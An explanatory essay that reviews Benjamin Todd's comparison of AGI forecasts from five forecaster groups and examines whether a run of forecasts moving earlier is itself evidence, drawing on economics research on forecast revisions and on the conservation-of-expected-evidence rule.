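# Benjamin Todd's review of shortening AGI forecasts, and whether the trend is itself evidence

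## Todd's review and the five groups of forecasters it compares

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or beats people across most cognitive work. There is no agreed test for it, and each survey or forecasting contest sets its own definition. A forecast date means little unless you know which definition the forecasters were given.

A person's *timeline* is their probability distribution over the date when AGI arrives, which includes how likely they think it is to arrive by 2030, 2050 or 2100. Their *median date* is the date by which they think AGI has a 50% chance of arriving, and their *25% date* is the date by which they think it has a 25% chance. Someone with a 25% date of 2032 and a median date of 2047 takes seriously the possibility that AGI arrives within a few years, but still thinks there is a 50% chance that it arrives after 2047 or never. An *update* is any change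 in such a date, whether it comes from new evidence or further thought.

On 21 March 2025 Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, published *When do experts expect AGI to arrive?*, a comparison of AGI forecasts written for non-experts (Todd, 2025). It covers five groups: leaders of AI companies, published AI researchers, users of the forecasting site Metaculus, a set of superforecasters (people with top records in tournaments on near-term political and economic questions) and a forecasting team called Samotsvety. The 2025 text of the article, later retitled *Shrinking AGI timelines*, opens with the finding that every group had shortened its estimates in recent years.

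80,000 Hours updated the review in February 2026, changing only the passage on Metaculus. The 2025 text gives the Metaculus forecast as a 25% chance of AGI by 2027 and 50% by 2031. The update gives 2029 and 2033, and Todd adds that both dates moved two years later over the last year. He didn't change the opening finding or the summary table, which still has the Metaculus date from January 2025. The table below reproduces his dates for a 25% chance of AGI.

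| Group | Forecast made | 25% date | Definition the forecasters used |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI company leaders | January 2025 | 2026 | Unclear |
| Published AI researchers | 2023 | about 2032 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers |
| Metaculus forecasters | January 2025 | 2027 | Four conditions, including robotic skill |
| Superforecasters | 2022 | 2047 | Four conditions, without robotic skill |
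| Samotsvety | 2023 | about 2029 | A hard Turing test |

The last two definitions differ from those in Todd's table, which gives both groups the Metaculus definition, because the forecasters' documents show that they used other ones. The forecasts were also made over a span of more than two years, during which many people changed their minds, so part of the spread between 2026 and 2047 reflects when each forecast was made.

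### Company leaders

There is no survey of AI company leaders, so Todd relies on their public statements. They were putting AGI two to five years away, and he says they "appear to have recently shortened their estimates". The clearest case is Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who went from "as soon as 10 years" in autumn 2024 to "probably three to five years away" by January 2025. Other leaders' statements are harder to interpret. Sam Altman of OpenAI said in January 2025 that his company knew how to build AGI, which expresses confidence but gives no date. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that month that powerful capabilities were two to three years away, but in 2023 he had already given two or three years for a model that could pass for a generally well-educated person in an hour's conversation. If those are the same milestone, which they may well not be, his forecast had moved later.

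Todd thinks the forecasts of AI company leaders deserve some weight, though they are easy to dismiss. Optimists about AI are the ones who end up running AI companies, and they need to raise money. They also have no particular skill in forecasting and have been too optimistic before. But they see the next generation of models first, and they have been among the most accurate about recent progress. He guesses that progress will be slower than they expect, "maybe only by a few years". The 2026 in his table is the least well supported of the five numbers, because he doesn't explain how he got it, and two to five years from January 2025 is 2027 to 2030.

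### Published AI researchers

A wider group of researchers, many of them in universities, should be less selected for enthusiasm about AI. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues contacted people who had published in the previous year at six leading AI venues. In October 2023 they received 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%. A very similar survey they ran in the summer of 2022 received 738 responses from authors at two of those venues. The 2023 invitations offered $50 and kept the topic vague so that people with strong views about the future of AI would not be overrepresented. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when human-level AI would come, which eases concern about bias but is less reassuring about their expertise.

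The milestone was "high-level machine intelligence", meaning that unaided machines can accomplish every task better *and* more cheaply than human workers. Todd's paraphrase has "or" instead of "and", which makes the milestone easier to reach. Respondents had to consider feasibility rather than adoption, and assume that science would continue without major disruption. Half of them gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of reaching the milestone, and the other half gave the probability of reaching it within 10, 20 and 40 years. Grace and colleagues then fitted a curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves.

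The averaged curve for 2023 reaches 50% in 2047, compared with 2060 for the 2022 curve. The date moved 13 years earlier between two surveys about fourteen months apart, after moving only one year earlier between 2016 and 2022. Todd calls 2047 a median estimate, but strictly it is the year the averaged curve reaches 50%, which extreme answers can shift more than they could shift a median.

The drop looks real, although question wording strongly affected the answers. Respondents who named years put the 50% point 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away, a gap larger than the whole 13-year shift. But even 34 years is less than the 37 years in the combined 2022 forecast, and respondents from the four added venues answered much like the others. The drop is concentrated in the middle of the distribution. The date for a 10% chance was 2025 in the 2016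 survey, 2029 in 2022 and 2027 in 2023, so the 2023 date was still two years later than the 2016 one.

Todd says these researchers have historically been too pessimistic, meaning that they expected advances later than they came. His example is writing concise, readable Python code for simple algorithms such as quicksort, given only a specification of a sorted list and some examples of lists being sorted. Respondents in 2022 expected this to be feasible around 2027, and those in 2023 expected it around 2025. Todd thinks AI could perhaps do it in 2023 and definitely by 2024. The survey counted a task as feasible once one of the best-resourced labs could achieve it within a year if it chose to, so the forecasts were somewhat further off than these dates suggest.

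One late forecast is weak evidence for a general conclusion, though, and some of the paper's other results point the other way. Of the 32 tasks in both surveys, 21 moved earlier and 11 moved later, with an average shift of one year. Among respondents who named years, only seven of the 32 shifts were statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and the Python task's was not. Of the 18 tasks that went back to 2016, 15 had moved later. Todd's remark that most of the other estimates "declined significantly" is right about the direction but overstates the size. Respondents moved the broad, distant milestone by 13 years but barely changed their dates for folding laundry or assembling LEGO.

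Grace and colleagues also asked when *all occupations* would be fully automatable, and the 50% date was 2116, down from 2164 the year before. The dates for occupations and tasks were about 70 years apart, though one would expect them to be close because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. The gap also exceeded 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. The researchers say they do not know why, but they point out two differences between the questions. Only people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue undisrupted. People asked about occupations first had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop staff and AI researchers one by one, and then name a job likely to be among the last to be automated.

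Todd suggests that respondents may picture a few jobs, such as the priesthood, that stay human even when machines are better at everything. That explanation does not fit well, since respondents were told to ignore aspects of an occupation for which being human is an intrinsic advantage. His other suggestion, that they were not thinking very carefully, fits better. His figure for this question, a 20% chance by 2079, is hard to reconcile with the published 10% by 2037 and 50% by 2116, because the probability would have to rise very slowly for four decades and then speed up. The choice of question matters a lot for his table, since on the occupations wording the researchers' 25% date would fall somewhere after 2037 instead of around 2032.

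Todd is sceptical of the specific numbers, but he accepts that in 2023 a significant fraction of researchers in the field thought something like AGI was a realistic near-term possibility. He expects they would have given earlier dates in 2025.

### Metaculus

Metaculus is a website where anyone can register, forecast public questions and see the combined result. Its question *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) opened in August 2020 and had 1,499 forecasters by early 2025. Their combined forecast then had a median date of April 2030 and gave a 25% chance of general AI by October 2026. Todd's figures from December 2024 are close to these. He reports that the median was 50 years away in 2020, so this forecast shortened more than any other in his review.

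The caption to Todd's chart describes the same fall, from 50 years to five, as a fall in the *mean* estimate, but the figures are almost certainly medians. The early 2025 forecast had a median of April 2030, which was about five years away at the time. Its mean would have been much later, because a quarter of the probability lay after April 2038 and 1.7% lay beyond 2199. Counting in "years away" also slightly exaggerates the trend, since a forecaster who never changed their date would have gone from 50 years to 46 over the same four years.

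A system counts as general AI on this question if it meets four conditions. The first, according to a mirror of the question, is reliably passing a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which judges ask difficult questions by text, image and audio to identify the machine. The other three are robotic skill, such as assembling a model car from written instructions, high scores on exam questions across many fields, and high scores on interview-level programming problems.

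Todd thinks this definition is too strict in one way and too lax in another. It requires robotics, so a system could do any remote job, or speed up scientific research, and still fail because its robotics weren't good enough. But it doesn't require long projects or new scientific ideas, so a system could meet all four conditions and still be unable to do most remote jobs. The first problem makes the Metaculus date later than the date of economically important AI, and the second makes it earlier. Nobody knows which effect is larger, so there is no simple correction.

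Todd says the site's combined forecasts have a good record on near-term political and economic events, but he doubts that this record carries over to forecasts of a radically new technology decades away. He also notes that the people who answer this question seem unusually keen on AI.

### The superforecasters of 2022

The latest date in the table comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran over four months in 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Participants worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and could win prizes for good ones. Hadshar (2023) reports the results on AI in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* Between 32 and 34 superforecasters answered the question about advanced AI, and their median date was 2060, with a 90% range from 2035 to 2120. The experts' median was 2046.

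Todd gives the superforecasters' 25% date as 2048 in his text and 2047 in his table. Hadshar lists only the 5%, 50% and 95% points, and a straight line between the first two crosses 25% in 2046, so Todd's date is about right, but his label is wrong. The tournament's four conditions were a two-hour adversarial Turing test, question-answering across many fields, interview-level programming problems, and learning the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* within 100 hours of play. None involved robotics. Hadshar describes this bar as lower than that of the Metaculus question on general AI, which had a median of 2040 at the end of October 2022. The superforecasters thus gave a later date for an easier target, so the two groups disagreed more than Todd's table implies.

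Their other answers depended heavily on wording. They put a 1% chance on the philosopher Nick Bostrom saying by 2030 that AGI exists, and about 21% by 2050. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters put only a 13% chance on there being AI by 2070 that could cheaply and fully replace human labour, or that transforms the world as deeply.

Todd discounts this group more than any other, because the forecasts closed a month before the release of ChatGPT, the superforecasters knew little about AI, and some of their predictions about the growth of computing power for training had already proved wrong. Hadshar is more neutral, and notes that nobody has yet tested superforecasters over such long ranges. That is still true. When the organisers looked back in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, they knew the outcomes of 38 of 172 questions, and those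 38 were all short-term.

This row does not support the claim that every group shortened its estimates, because Todd cites only one forecast by these superforecasters. It is plausible that they shortened their estimates after ChatGPT, but the review contains no evidence that they did. Some of the tournament's teams listed the recent shortening of other people's forecasts among their reasons for expecting AI sooner.

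### Samotsvety

Samotsvety is a small team of forecasters with very strong records, some of them superforecasters, who had spent weeks discussing AI risk together. The research group Epoch AI rated their timeline the best of the judgment-based forecasts it reviewed. Samotsvety (2023) averaged eight members' forecasts of AGI from January 2023, giving 31% by 2030 and 63% by 2050, with a median date of 2041. Individual medians ranged from 2034 to 2060. Todd reports about 28% by 2030, which matches none of the published averages. The error doesn't affect the 25% date, which is still about 2029 when interpolated between 10% by 2026 and 31% by 2030.

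The team's definition was a Turing test against a person more knowledgeable than 95% of the population, with experts on hand to help. Members were to apply it "in spirit". This definition also differs from the Metaculus one, and it contains no mention of robots.

Samotsvety (2022) gave a 32% chance within 20 years, or by 2042, and four months later the same team gave 50% by 2041. Some of this apparently large shift must come from a change of target, though there is no way to say how much. The 2022 forecast was for AI that transforms the world as much as cheap, complete substitutes for human labour would, which is much more demanding than the later target of passing for human in conversation. The team attributed the change to more time to think, less reliance on purely historical base rates, and extensive hands-on use of new models.

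Todd says these forecasters have an extremely good record and knew more about AI than the superforecasters did. But he worries that people who join such a group are more likely to have already thought AI was a big deal. Samotsvety raised the same worry, and added that the record comes mostly from questions that resolve within a year.

### What Todd concludes

Todd gives some weight to all five groups. He says the experts consider AGI before 2030 "a realistic possibility", though many expect it to take much longer, and he concludes that expert opinion neither rules in nor rules out AGI before 2030. The errors in his table do not undermine this modest claim. If anything, they support it, because forecasters who disagree this much, and whose answers shift by decades with the wording of the question, cannot rule anything out.

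Todd uses the example of an airplane to show how a non-expert should respond to such disagreement. If 30% of experts say your plane is going to explode and 70% say it will not, he argues, you should act as though there is a significant risk, even though the experts have not reached a consensus.

The analogy is a good argument for taking AGI before 2030 seriously, but not for expecting it. A precaution that costs C and would avert a loss L is worth taking whenever the probability p of the disaster satisfies p × L > C. If the loss is a hundred times the cost, any probability above 1% is enough, so the passenger should get off the plane whether the chance of disaster is 5% or 30%. For the same reason, we can't use the analogy to work out whether the chance of AGI before 2030 is 5%, 30% or even 60%. Nor is a 30% share of experts the same as a 30% probability, especially when Todd has just explained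 why none of the experts is especially reliable. And preparing for early AGI may cost much more than missing a flight, in which case the exact probability starts to matter again.

Todd writes that he mostly prefers to think about when AGI will arrive "bottom up", from the causes of progress, as he does in his companion article, *The case for AGI by 2030* (Todd, 2025). There he argues from growth in computing power and in the AI research workforce, from models that improve by thinking for longer, and from systems that can carry out projects of many steps. He expects that growth to run into bottlenecks around 2030, so that either transformative AI arrives by about then or progress slows considerably. Readers can check each part of this argument against spending, chip production and test results, which they cannot do with a survey respondent's hunch about 2047. The shortening forecasts play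 a smaller part in his thinking. He reports the trend in his review but does not extrapolate it to get an earlier date.

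## Why a run of earlier forecasts might point to a still earlier date

Other people have gone further than Todd and treated the movement of the forecasts as evidence in its own right. If forecasters keep having to correct themselves in the same direction, the thought goes, they probably haven't finished correcting. Written out in full, this trend-of-updates argument has four steps:

1. Forecasts of AGI have repeatedly moved earlier.
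2. Forecasts that keep moving one way usually do so because of *underreaction*: forecasters move by less than the evidence warrants, and have to make up the difference later.
3. So the next revision will probably be towards an earlier date too.
4. So anyone who notices this should move to the earlier date now.

When a reader of *The case for AGI by 2030* cited the survey of AI researchers against him, Todd replied, "I expect their answers in the next survey will be shorter again." He based this on their past pessimism, but the prediction hardly needs that reason, because the researchers had last answered before they could have seen the models of 2024 and early 2025. It is fairly safe to expect people to catch up with news that is already public, but much less safe to expect future news to shorten their dates again.

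On LessWrong, a discussion forum for people interested in reasoning and AI, the advice to move now is called "just update all the way". An essay there, *Somewhat against "just update all the way"*, describes the complaint behind it. Someone's probability that AI is a serious risk rises year after year, and onlookers say that this person should notice the trend and jump to the end of it. The essay mostly argues against the advice, because a small chance of a large fall in the probability can balance a steady rise. It makes an exception for people whose doubts rest on one specific obstacle, who should drop those doubts all at once if the obstacle disappears. A reader of the essay raises a more basic objection, that nobody knows where "all the way" is until the updates have stopped.

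### Extending the line until it meets the calendar

The crudest way to project the trend is to extend it in a straight line. In a March LessWrong post, *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*, Chris_Leong (2023) pointed out how close the Metaculus forecast dates had come. A commenter, Gabe M, then plotted the forecast date for general AI against the date the forecast was made and fitted a line. The forecast date had been getting 5.5 years earlier with each year that passed. Gabe M extended the line and found that the forecast date would match the current date on 9 October 2025.

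The arithmetic is simple. Suppose that AGI is G years away according to today's forecast, and that the forecast date falls by f years each year. After t years the forecast date lies G − ft years from today, and the calendar has advanced by t. They meet when

G − ft = t, which gives t = G / (1 + f).

The 1 stands for the passage of time, and f for the number of years the forecast date moves earlier each year. If the forecast starts ten years away, as in Chris_Leong's title, and moves 5.5 years earlier per year, t is 10 / 6.5, or about a year and a half, and the current date reaches the forecast date in October 2024.

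That is a year earlier than Gabe M's answer, though the slope is the same. Gabe M's line has the predicted date meeting the current date in October 2025. With that slope, the line must have given a date about 16.5 years away in March 2023, when the forecast itself was only about ten years away. The line therefore fitted badly at the end from which Gabe M extended it. Another commenter, gwern, saw why. The plot looked like an upside-down V, with the forecast drifting later throughout 2021 and then dropping steeply, so a single straight line could not follow both parts.

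Gabe M tried again with the data from 2022 onwards. The fall was now 16 years per year, and the crossing came on 31 October 2023, then about seven months away. The table also covers the drift of 2021 and the year to February 2026, when the Metaculus median moved two years later, according to 80,000 Hours.

| Period used for the slope | Yearly fall in the forecast date | Crossing date |
|---|---|---|
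| All data to March 2023, first download | 6.5 years | June 2025 |
| All data to March 2023, second download | 5.5 years | 9 October 2025 |
| 2022 to March 2023 | 16 years | 31 October 2023 |
| 2021 only | Below zero (the date rose) | Later than the forecast itself, or never |
| Year to February 2026 | −2 years | Never |

When the forecast moves later by a year or more per year, 1 + f is zero or negative and the lines don't meet in the future. The same method can therefore give anything from "this autumn" to "never", depending on the start date chosen for the trend. A third commenter, dsj, made this objection at the time and suggested that the data might equally show one steep drop in early 2022 and little movement since. On that reading, f is roughly zero and the extrapolated date is the forecast date.

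Both of Gabe M's dates have passed. In July 2026, the median Metaculus forecast for general AI was 8 November 2030. Gabe M offered the crossing only on the assumption that updating would continue at the same pace, though, and did not recommend adopting it.

The following year, the investment firm ARK Invest published a more polished version in *Big Ideas 2024* (2024). Its chart shows the Metaculus wait for general AI shrinking in steps from 80 years to 8, and continues it with two lines, one for the case in which the forecast is "well-tuned" and one for the case in which "forecast error continues". The vertical scale is logarithmic, so a straight line shrinks the wait by the same proportion each year and never reaches zero. The choice of scale therefore affects the projected date. Some of the history is also reconstructed from forecasts of a weaker milestone. This must be true of the 80-year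 figure, because it is an average from before GPT-3 and the general-AI question opened only afterwards.

The weak point of the argument is the phrase "forecast error". Forecasters had *revised* their dates by decades, but nobody knew how large their errors were, since AGI had not arrived. Calling the whole revision an error assumes that the latest forecast is right, and extrapolating that error to a still earlier date contradicts the assumption.

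### How economists detect underreaction

A better version of the argument relies on evidence that forecasters in general revise their forecasts too little, rather than on extending the trend line. Economists have been collecting such evidence for decades.

Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, started from the idea that a good forecast uses everything known when it is made, including all earlier forecasts, so only new information should change it. If last month's revision helps to predict this month's, the forecaster left something out last month. Nordhaus checked forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices, and found that successive revisions were positively correlated in 50 of 51 tests, meaning that forecasters who had just raised a forecast tended to raise it again. This is the best support for the claim that runs come from underreaction.

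Another test uses the outcome. Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2015), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, proposed checking whether a revision predicts the error that remains after it:

outcome − new forecast = α + β × (new forecast − old forecast) + noise.

A β of zero means the revision was about the right size. A positive β means forecasters moved in the right direction but not far enough, and a negative β means they moved too far. Coibion and Gorodnichenko found widespread evidence, in US and international data, that forecasters are slow to absorb information.

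β is not always positive, though. Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *Learning About the Long Run*, ran the same regression on two American series. For forecasts of the interest rate on three-month Treasury bills, made three quarters ahead, β was 0.62, so each extra percentage point of upward revision went with an outcome 0.62 points further above the new forecast. For the Congressional Budget Office's forecasts of economic growth, β was close to zero one and two years ahead, but −1.63 at four years and −1.46 at five. At those longer horizons, the forecasters overreacted so strongly that they would have done better, on average, to keep the old forecast.

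Neither coefficient has anything to do with AI, but both can be applied to AGI forecasts as an illustration. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, the 50% date moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. Leaving α aside, the Treasury-bill coefficient implies moving it another eight years earlier, to 2039, while the five-year growth coefficient implies moving it 19 years later, to 2066. Two series are too few to show that long-range forecasts generally overreact, but they are enough to show that we can't assume forecasters underreact when they forecast decades ahead.

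Economists have often found that the average of many forecasts underreacts to new information while the individual forecasters overreact. One explanation is that each person sees a noisy signal and sensibly discounts it. Averaging cancels out the noise but not the discounting, so the average moves too slowly even though no forecaster has made a mistake. This somewhat supports the trend-of-updates argument, because someone could in principle improve on a Metaculus median by moving further in the direction it has been shifting, without assuming that the forecasters are irrational.

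Nobody can say what β is for AGI forecasts, because the regression needs outcomes and there is no outcome yet. Nordhaus's test needs only revisions, but it needs a lot of them, preferably for many different events. Nordhaus and Durlauf had about 1,200 revisions in *Empirical Tests of the Rationality of Economic Forecasters*. *Rational expectations and fixed event forecasts*, a Bank of England paper on British inflation, used seven events, with fund managers forecasting each inflation figure about 23 times as its date approached. Even that is not much data. Clements (1997), in *Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts*, worked out how to pool events because the test is weak with few forecasts.

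The surveys of 2016, 2022 and 2023 yield two revisions, of one year and 13 years, and so only one case in which an earlier revision could have predicted a later one. Metaculus has far more data points and about 1,900 forecasters, but they are all forecasting the same single event. When ChatGPT surprised company leaders, researchers and amateur forecasters in the same winter, their shorter forecasts reflected one shared surprise. People also ask what a run of revisions means because they have noticed one, and they rarely write about technology forecasts that moved up and down.

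### Runs that have other causes

Slow but rational learning can produce the same pattern as underreaction. Farmer and colleagues model interest rates as the sum of a lasting component and a temporary one, and their forecasters see only the total. The forecasters begin in 1951, after a long history of stable rates under gold and silver standards, so they reasonably expect most movements to fade. When rates then climb and stay high, they treat each rise as partly temporary, predict that rates will partly fall back, and have to revise upwards again, even though they apply Bayes' rule correctly throughout. In simulations where Farmer and colleagues knew the true process, the forecasters' estimates of it were still far off after 70 years.

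The simulations also show why an onlooker can't easily use this. Forecasters underreacted when they began by expecting too little persistence, and overreacted when they began by expecting too much. To predict the direction of the next revision, you would have to know which of these errors they started with, and if you knew that you would hardly need their forecasts. Farmer and colleagues cite a practical example from Bianchi, Ludvigson and Ma, who found that adding past revisions to a forecasting model made its predictions of new data *worse*, even though those revisions were correlated with forecasters' errors in hindsight. This is a serious problem for the advice to move now, even if forecasters do underreact.

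Slow learning about AI might look like the experience one reader described in a comment on the LessWrong essay about updating all the way. This reader's median date had moved from about 2050 to between 2030 and 2035, nearly always in the same direction. At first they had put a 30% chance on progress in language models not continuing. OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3, and then Minerva, a model that was good at mathematics, gradually removed that doubt. Such a run must end once the doubt is gone, and dropping a 30% doubt entirely can raise the probability of everything else by a factor of at most 1 / 0.7, or about 1.4.

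A group's forecast can also move without anybody in it changing their mind. Suppose five forecasters have median dates of 2035, 2045, 2060, 2070 and 2080, so the middle date is 2060. Four newcomers join because AI is in the news, and each of them says 2030. The middle date of the nine is now 2035, a fall of 25 years, though none of the original five changed their forecast. This can happen on an open site such as Metaculus, whose general-AI question gained about 400 forecasters between early 2025 and July 2026. Measuring the effect would require following the same people over time. If newcomers explain a large part of a fall, the next movement depends on who joins next, and the past trend is little help in predicting that.

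The argument would be weakest if forecasters have moved *too far* because they count each other's changes of mind as fresh evidence. Another reader of the same LessWrong essay described how this happens. You hear one person after another announce a new belief, but never the evidence that convinced them. Each announcement should move you a little, but if they all saw the same evidence, together they can easily move you further than seeing it yourself would have.

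Suppose you think there is a 10% chance of AGI within ten years, which is odds of 1 to 9, and a new model is strong enough evidence to double those odds. You should end up at 2 to 9, or 18%. Now suppose you never see the model, but hear ten acquaintances say that it has shortened their timelines. You are cautious, and raise your odds by only a fifth each time. Ten such steps multiply the odds by 1.2 to the tenth power, which is about 6.2, and take you to 41%. You should then go back towards 18%. Extending the trend would make the mistake worse, even though a long series of small steps in the same direction looks like underreaction from the outside.

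Matthew Barnett's *Updating my AI timelines* (December 2022) shows how hard it is to separate the two kinds of evidence. Earlier that year, Barnett had offered to bet against people who expected AGI soon. Now he gave a median date of 2047 for transformative AI, defined as AI that pushes world economic growth above 30% a year, or something comparably significant. Most of his reasons concerned the technology. Using ChatGPT had persuaded him that long chains of reasoning were less of a barrier for language models than he had thought, and he had built a forecasting model with a median of 2037. He had also cut the delay he expected from regulation from 20 years to between 3 and 10. His other reason was that almost everyone else was shortening their timelines, apart from a few people such as the economist Robin Hanson and those who already expected transformative AI within 5 to 15 years. He thought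 a substantial update was appropriate "even after adjusting for the bandwagon effect".

That was reasonable, because other people's opinions are evidence, particularly when they know things you don't, and he was unusually open about it. But he did not say how large the adjustment was, and it is hard to see how he could have worked it out. ChatGPT had been public for only a week or so, and some of the people who had changed their minds had presumably been trying it too, so it affected his forecast both directly and through them. Anyone who then shortened their own timeline because a well-known sceptic had done so would have counted the same evidence again.

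## What probability theory says about predictable changes of mind

People on both sides of the dispute over updating all the way appeal to the same rule of probability. The AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, gave it its name. Under this rule, your present probability must equal the average of the probabilities you expect to hold after seeing the evidence, with each one weighted by how likely you think it is. In symbols,

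P(H) = Σ P(e) × P(H | e).

H is a hypothesis, such as "AGI arrives by 2035", and the sum runs over every result e that you might observe. P(H | e) is the probability you would give H after observing e. The proof takes two lines:

P(H) = Σ P(H and e), because exactly one of the results will occur.

P(H and e) = P(e) × P(H | e), by the definition of conditional probability.

Yudkowsky's example comes from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and described in 1631 how their accusers reasoned. They took a bad life as proof of a woman's guilt, and a good life as proof too, because witches try to appear virtuous. But if both findings would raise the probability of guilt, the average probability after learning about her life is higher than the present one, and the rule requires the two to be equal. The accuser must either start from a higher probability or accept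 that one of the findings counts in her favour.

Those who say "update all the way" read the rule as an instruction. According to the LessWrong wiki entry *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, anyone who can foresee updating in a particular direction should do so now: "Once you know your destination, you are already there." Yudkowsky took this view in April 2022, when the Metaculus forecast for a weaker kind of AGI had just shortened by about five years. He complained of having to watch others "slowly update in excruciatingly predictable directions", and said that a sane person's beliefs would follow a random walk.

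The rule doesn't make the direction of a rational person's next update unpredictable, but both supporters and critics of the trend-of-updates argument assume it does. Critics can use the rule to argue that a rational forecaster has already allowed for everything they know, including the trend, so their next revision should be as likely to go one way as the other, and a predictable trend can't be evidence of anything.

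### A likely rise and an unlikely fall

Suppose you think there is an 80% chance that AI progress stays on trend for the next two years. If it does, you will put the chance of AGI by 2035 at 60%, and if it doesn't, at 10%. Your probability today should then be

0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 10% = 50%.

If you are 80% sure you will soon raise this figure by 10 points, but see a 20% chance of lowering it by 40, the expected change is zero and you have no reason to raise it now. The rule requires only that the average change be zero, so one direction can still be more likely than the other. Lewis (2023) explains this at length in *Rational predictions often update predictably*.

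The same thing can happen several times in a row. Suppose that AGI by 2035 depends on three technical steps all succeeding, and that each has an 80% chance of success regardless of the earlier results. The starting probability is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%.

| Steps achieved | Probability of AGI by 2035 | Change if the next step succeeds (80%) | Change if it fails (20%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | +13 points | −51 points |
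| One | 64% | +16 points | −64 points |
| Two | 80% | +20 points | −80 points |
| Three | 100% | none | none |

About half the time, this rational forecaster goes from 51% to 64%, 80% and 100% without ever turning back. An onlooker who sees the first three figures may well say that the forecaster should go straight to 100%. The onlooker will be right four times out of five, but will still be the worse forecaster. The Brier score measures average squared error, so lower is better. Here, saying 80% scores 0.16 on average and saying 100% scores 0.20.

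This makes it hard to tell foresight from overconfidence. Lewis imagines ten events to which a well-calibrated crowd gives a 90% probability and a bolder forecaster gives 99%. Nine of them happen, so the crowd moves toward the bolder forecaster's view nine times and away from it once. The bolder forecaster looks impressive but has the worse score. Jotto999 (2022), in *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, made a related complaint about Yudkowsky, who criticised the Metaculus forecasts without publishing a scoreable forecast of his own.

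The LessWrong post *Somewhat against "just update all the way"* traces the advice to a misreading of the rule, and gives a case in which the passage of time alone produces a steady rise. Suppose you believe that AI will end in catastrophe unless someone finds a way to make it safe, which could happen at any moment. Every month without a solution makes catastrophe slightly more likely, while a solution would sharply lower the probability. The probability of AGI by a fixed date moves in the opposite direction. It falls with each month that passes without AGI, because less time remains for AGI to arrive, and the unlikely large jump is upwards. If someone's probability of AGI by 2035 has been rising steadily, they must have received new information or reconsidered.

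Lewis also argues that you should usually expect to move towards whatever you already think more likely. Say you gave Emmanuel Macron a 60% chance of re-election in early 2022. Good news for him might take you to 63% and bad news to 54%. For those to average 60%, good news has to be twice as likely as bad. By the same reasoning, someone who gives AGI by 2035 a 20% chance should mostly expect their estimate to drift down towards zero.

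There are exceptions, and AGI may be one. Katja Grace, the first author of the survey of AI researchers, suggested an example that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses in his essay *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023). You are in a boat, and there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is no waterfall, you will see a sign saying so after one mile. One waterfall in ten is big enough to kill you, so your risk of death is 8%. You will probably pass the one-mile point without seeing a sign, and your risk will rise to 10%, though you will still expect to survive. Someone who expects AI progress to continue for some years, but doubts that it will lead to AGI by 2035, is in a similar position. They can expect their probability of AGI by 2035 to rise for a while and still think it unlikely.

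### How large a rise anyone can expect

In the boat example, the expected rise is only two percentage points. Carlsmith's general limit is that you should never think there is more than a 1 in *x* chance that your probability will grow *x*-fold. To see why, let p be your present probability and q the chance that it reaches x × p. Those cases contribute at least q × x × p to the average of your later probabilities, and the other cases can't contribute less than zero. The average has to be p, so q can't be more than 1/x.

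The three-step forecaster is exactly at this limit, since going from 51% to 100% multiplies the probability by 1.95 and has a 1 in 1.95 chance of happening. The limit matters most to people who start low. Someone who gives AGI by 2035 a 5% chance should be at least 90% sure that they will never reach 50%. If they do reach it, either something happened that they thought very unlikely, or 5% was wrong to begin with. The size of a rise relative to its starting point is therefore a better sign of an earlier mistake than the number of steps. But even a clear mistake in the old figure doesn't show that the new figure is too low.

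Carlsmith found such a mistake in his own estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2070. In 2021 he put it at 5%, and gave a 65% chance that the kind of advanced AI he was worried about would exist by that year. Together these figures implied that he would put the risk at only about 8% if he learned that such systems were coming. On reflection he expected to be much more frightened than that, and he soon more than doubled his estimate.

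This is a sound reason to update now, and it doesn't depend on a trend in forecasts. In the 50% example above, two more years of on-trend progress would raise your probability to 60%. If you imagine those two years honestly and find that you would then be at 85%, your probability today should be 0.8 × 85% + 0.2 × 10%, or 70%. Carlsmith works through a similar case with GPT-6, then hypothetical. A person who expects GPT-6 to be impressive, but underestimates how strongly they will react to it, puts the risk of catastrophe at 18% when their later reactions imply 42%. They could also lose money. Suppose they expect that, once they have seen the model, a ticket that pays $100 in a catastrophe will be worth $20 to them. They agree to sell it for $30 at that point, but then find that they value it at $50.

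Some people say that once they understood a subject properly, almost any fact about it would have moved their view in the same direction. A LessWrong post about one of Yudkowsky's remarks, *Understanding Eliezer's "Any Fact Would Move Me in the Same Direction"*, describes this experience and the suspicion that it breaks the rule. It does if the person expected the shift but didn't adjust their estimate beforehand. If every result you can imagine would raise your probability, you have the accuser's problem, and your current probability is too low.

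Carlsmith adds that you should defer in this way to your later view only if you expect it to be the better one. People with a phobia of flying know that a crash will seem much more likely to them once they are on the plane, but they shouldn't raise their estimate today. Carlsmith also cautions against holding a new estimate down to stay consistent with an old one. The old estimate may have been wrong, and few people who give one have worked out what they would think after every possible piece of news. If it was wrong, Carlsmith advises saying "oops" and adopting the new one.

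### Median dates can drift on average

The rule applies to probabilities, and also to the mean date of arrival if you are sure that AGI will arrive eventually, since otherwise there is no finite mean. It doesn't apply to median dates or 25% dates, which Todd's review and most other reports of AGI forecasts give.

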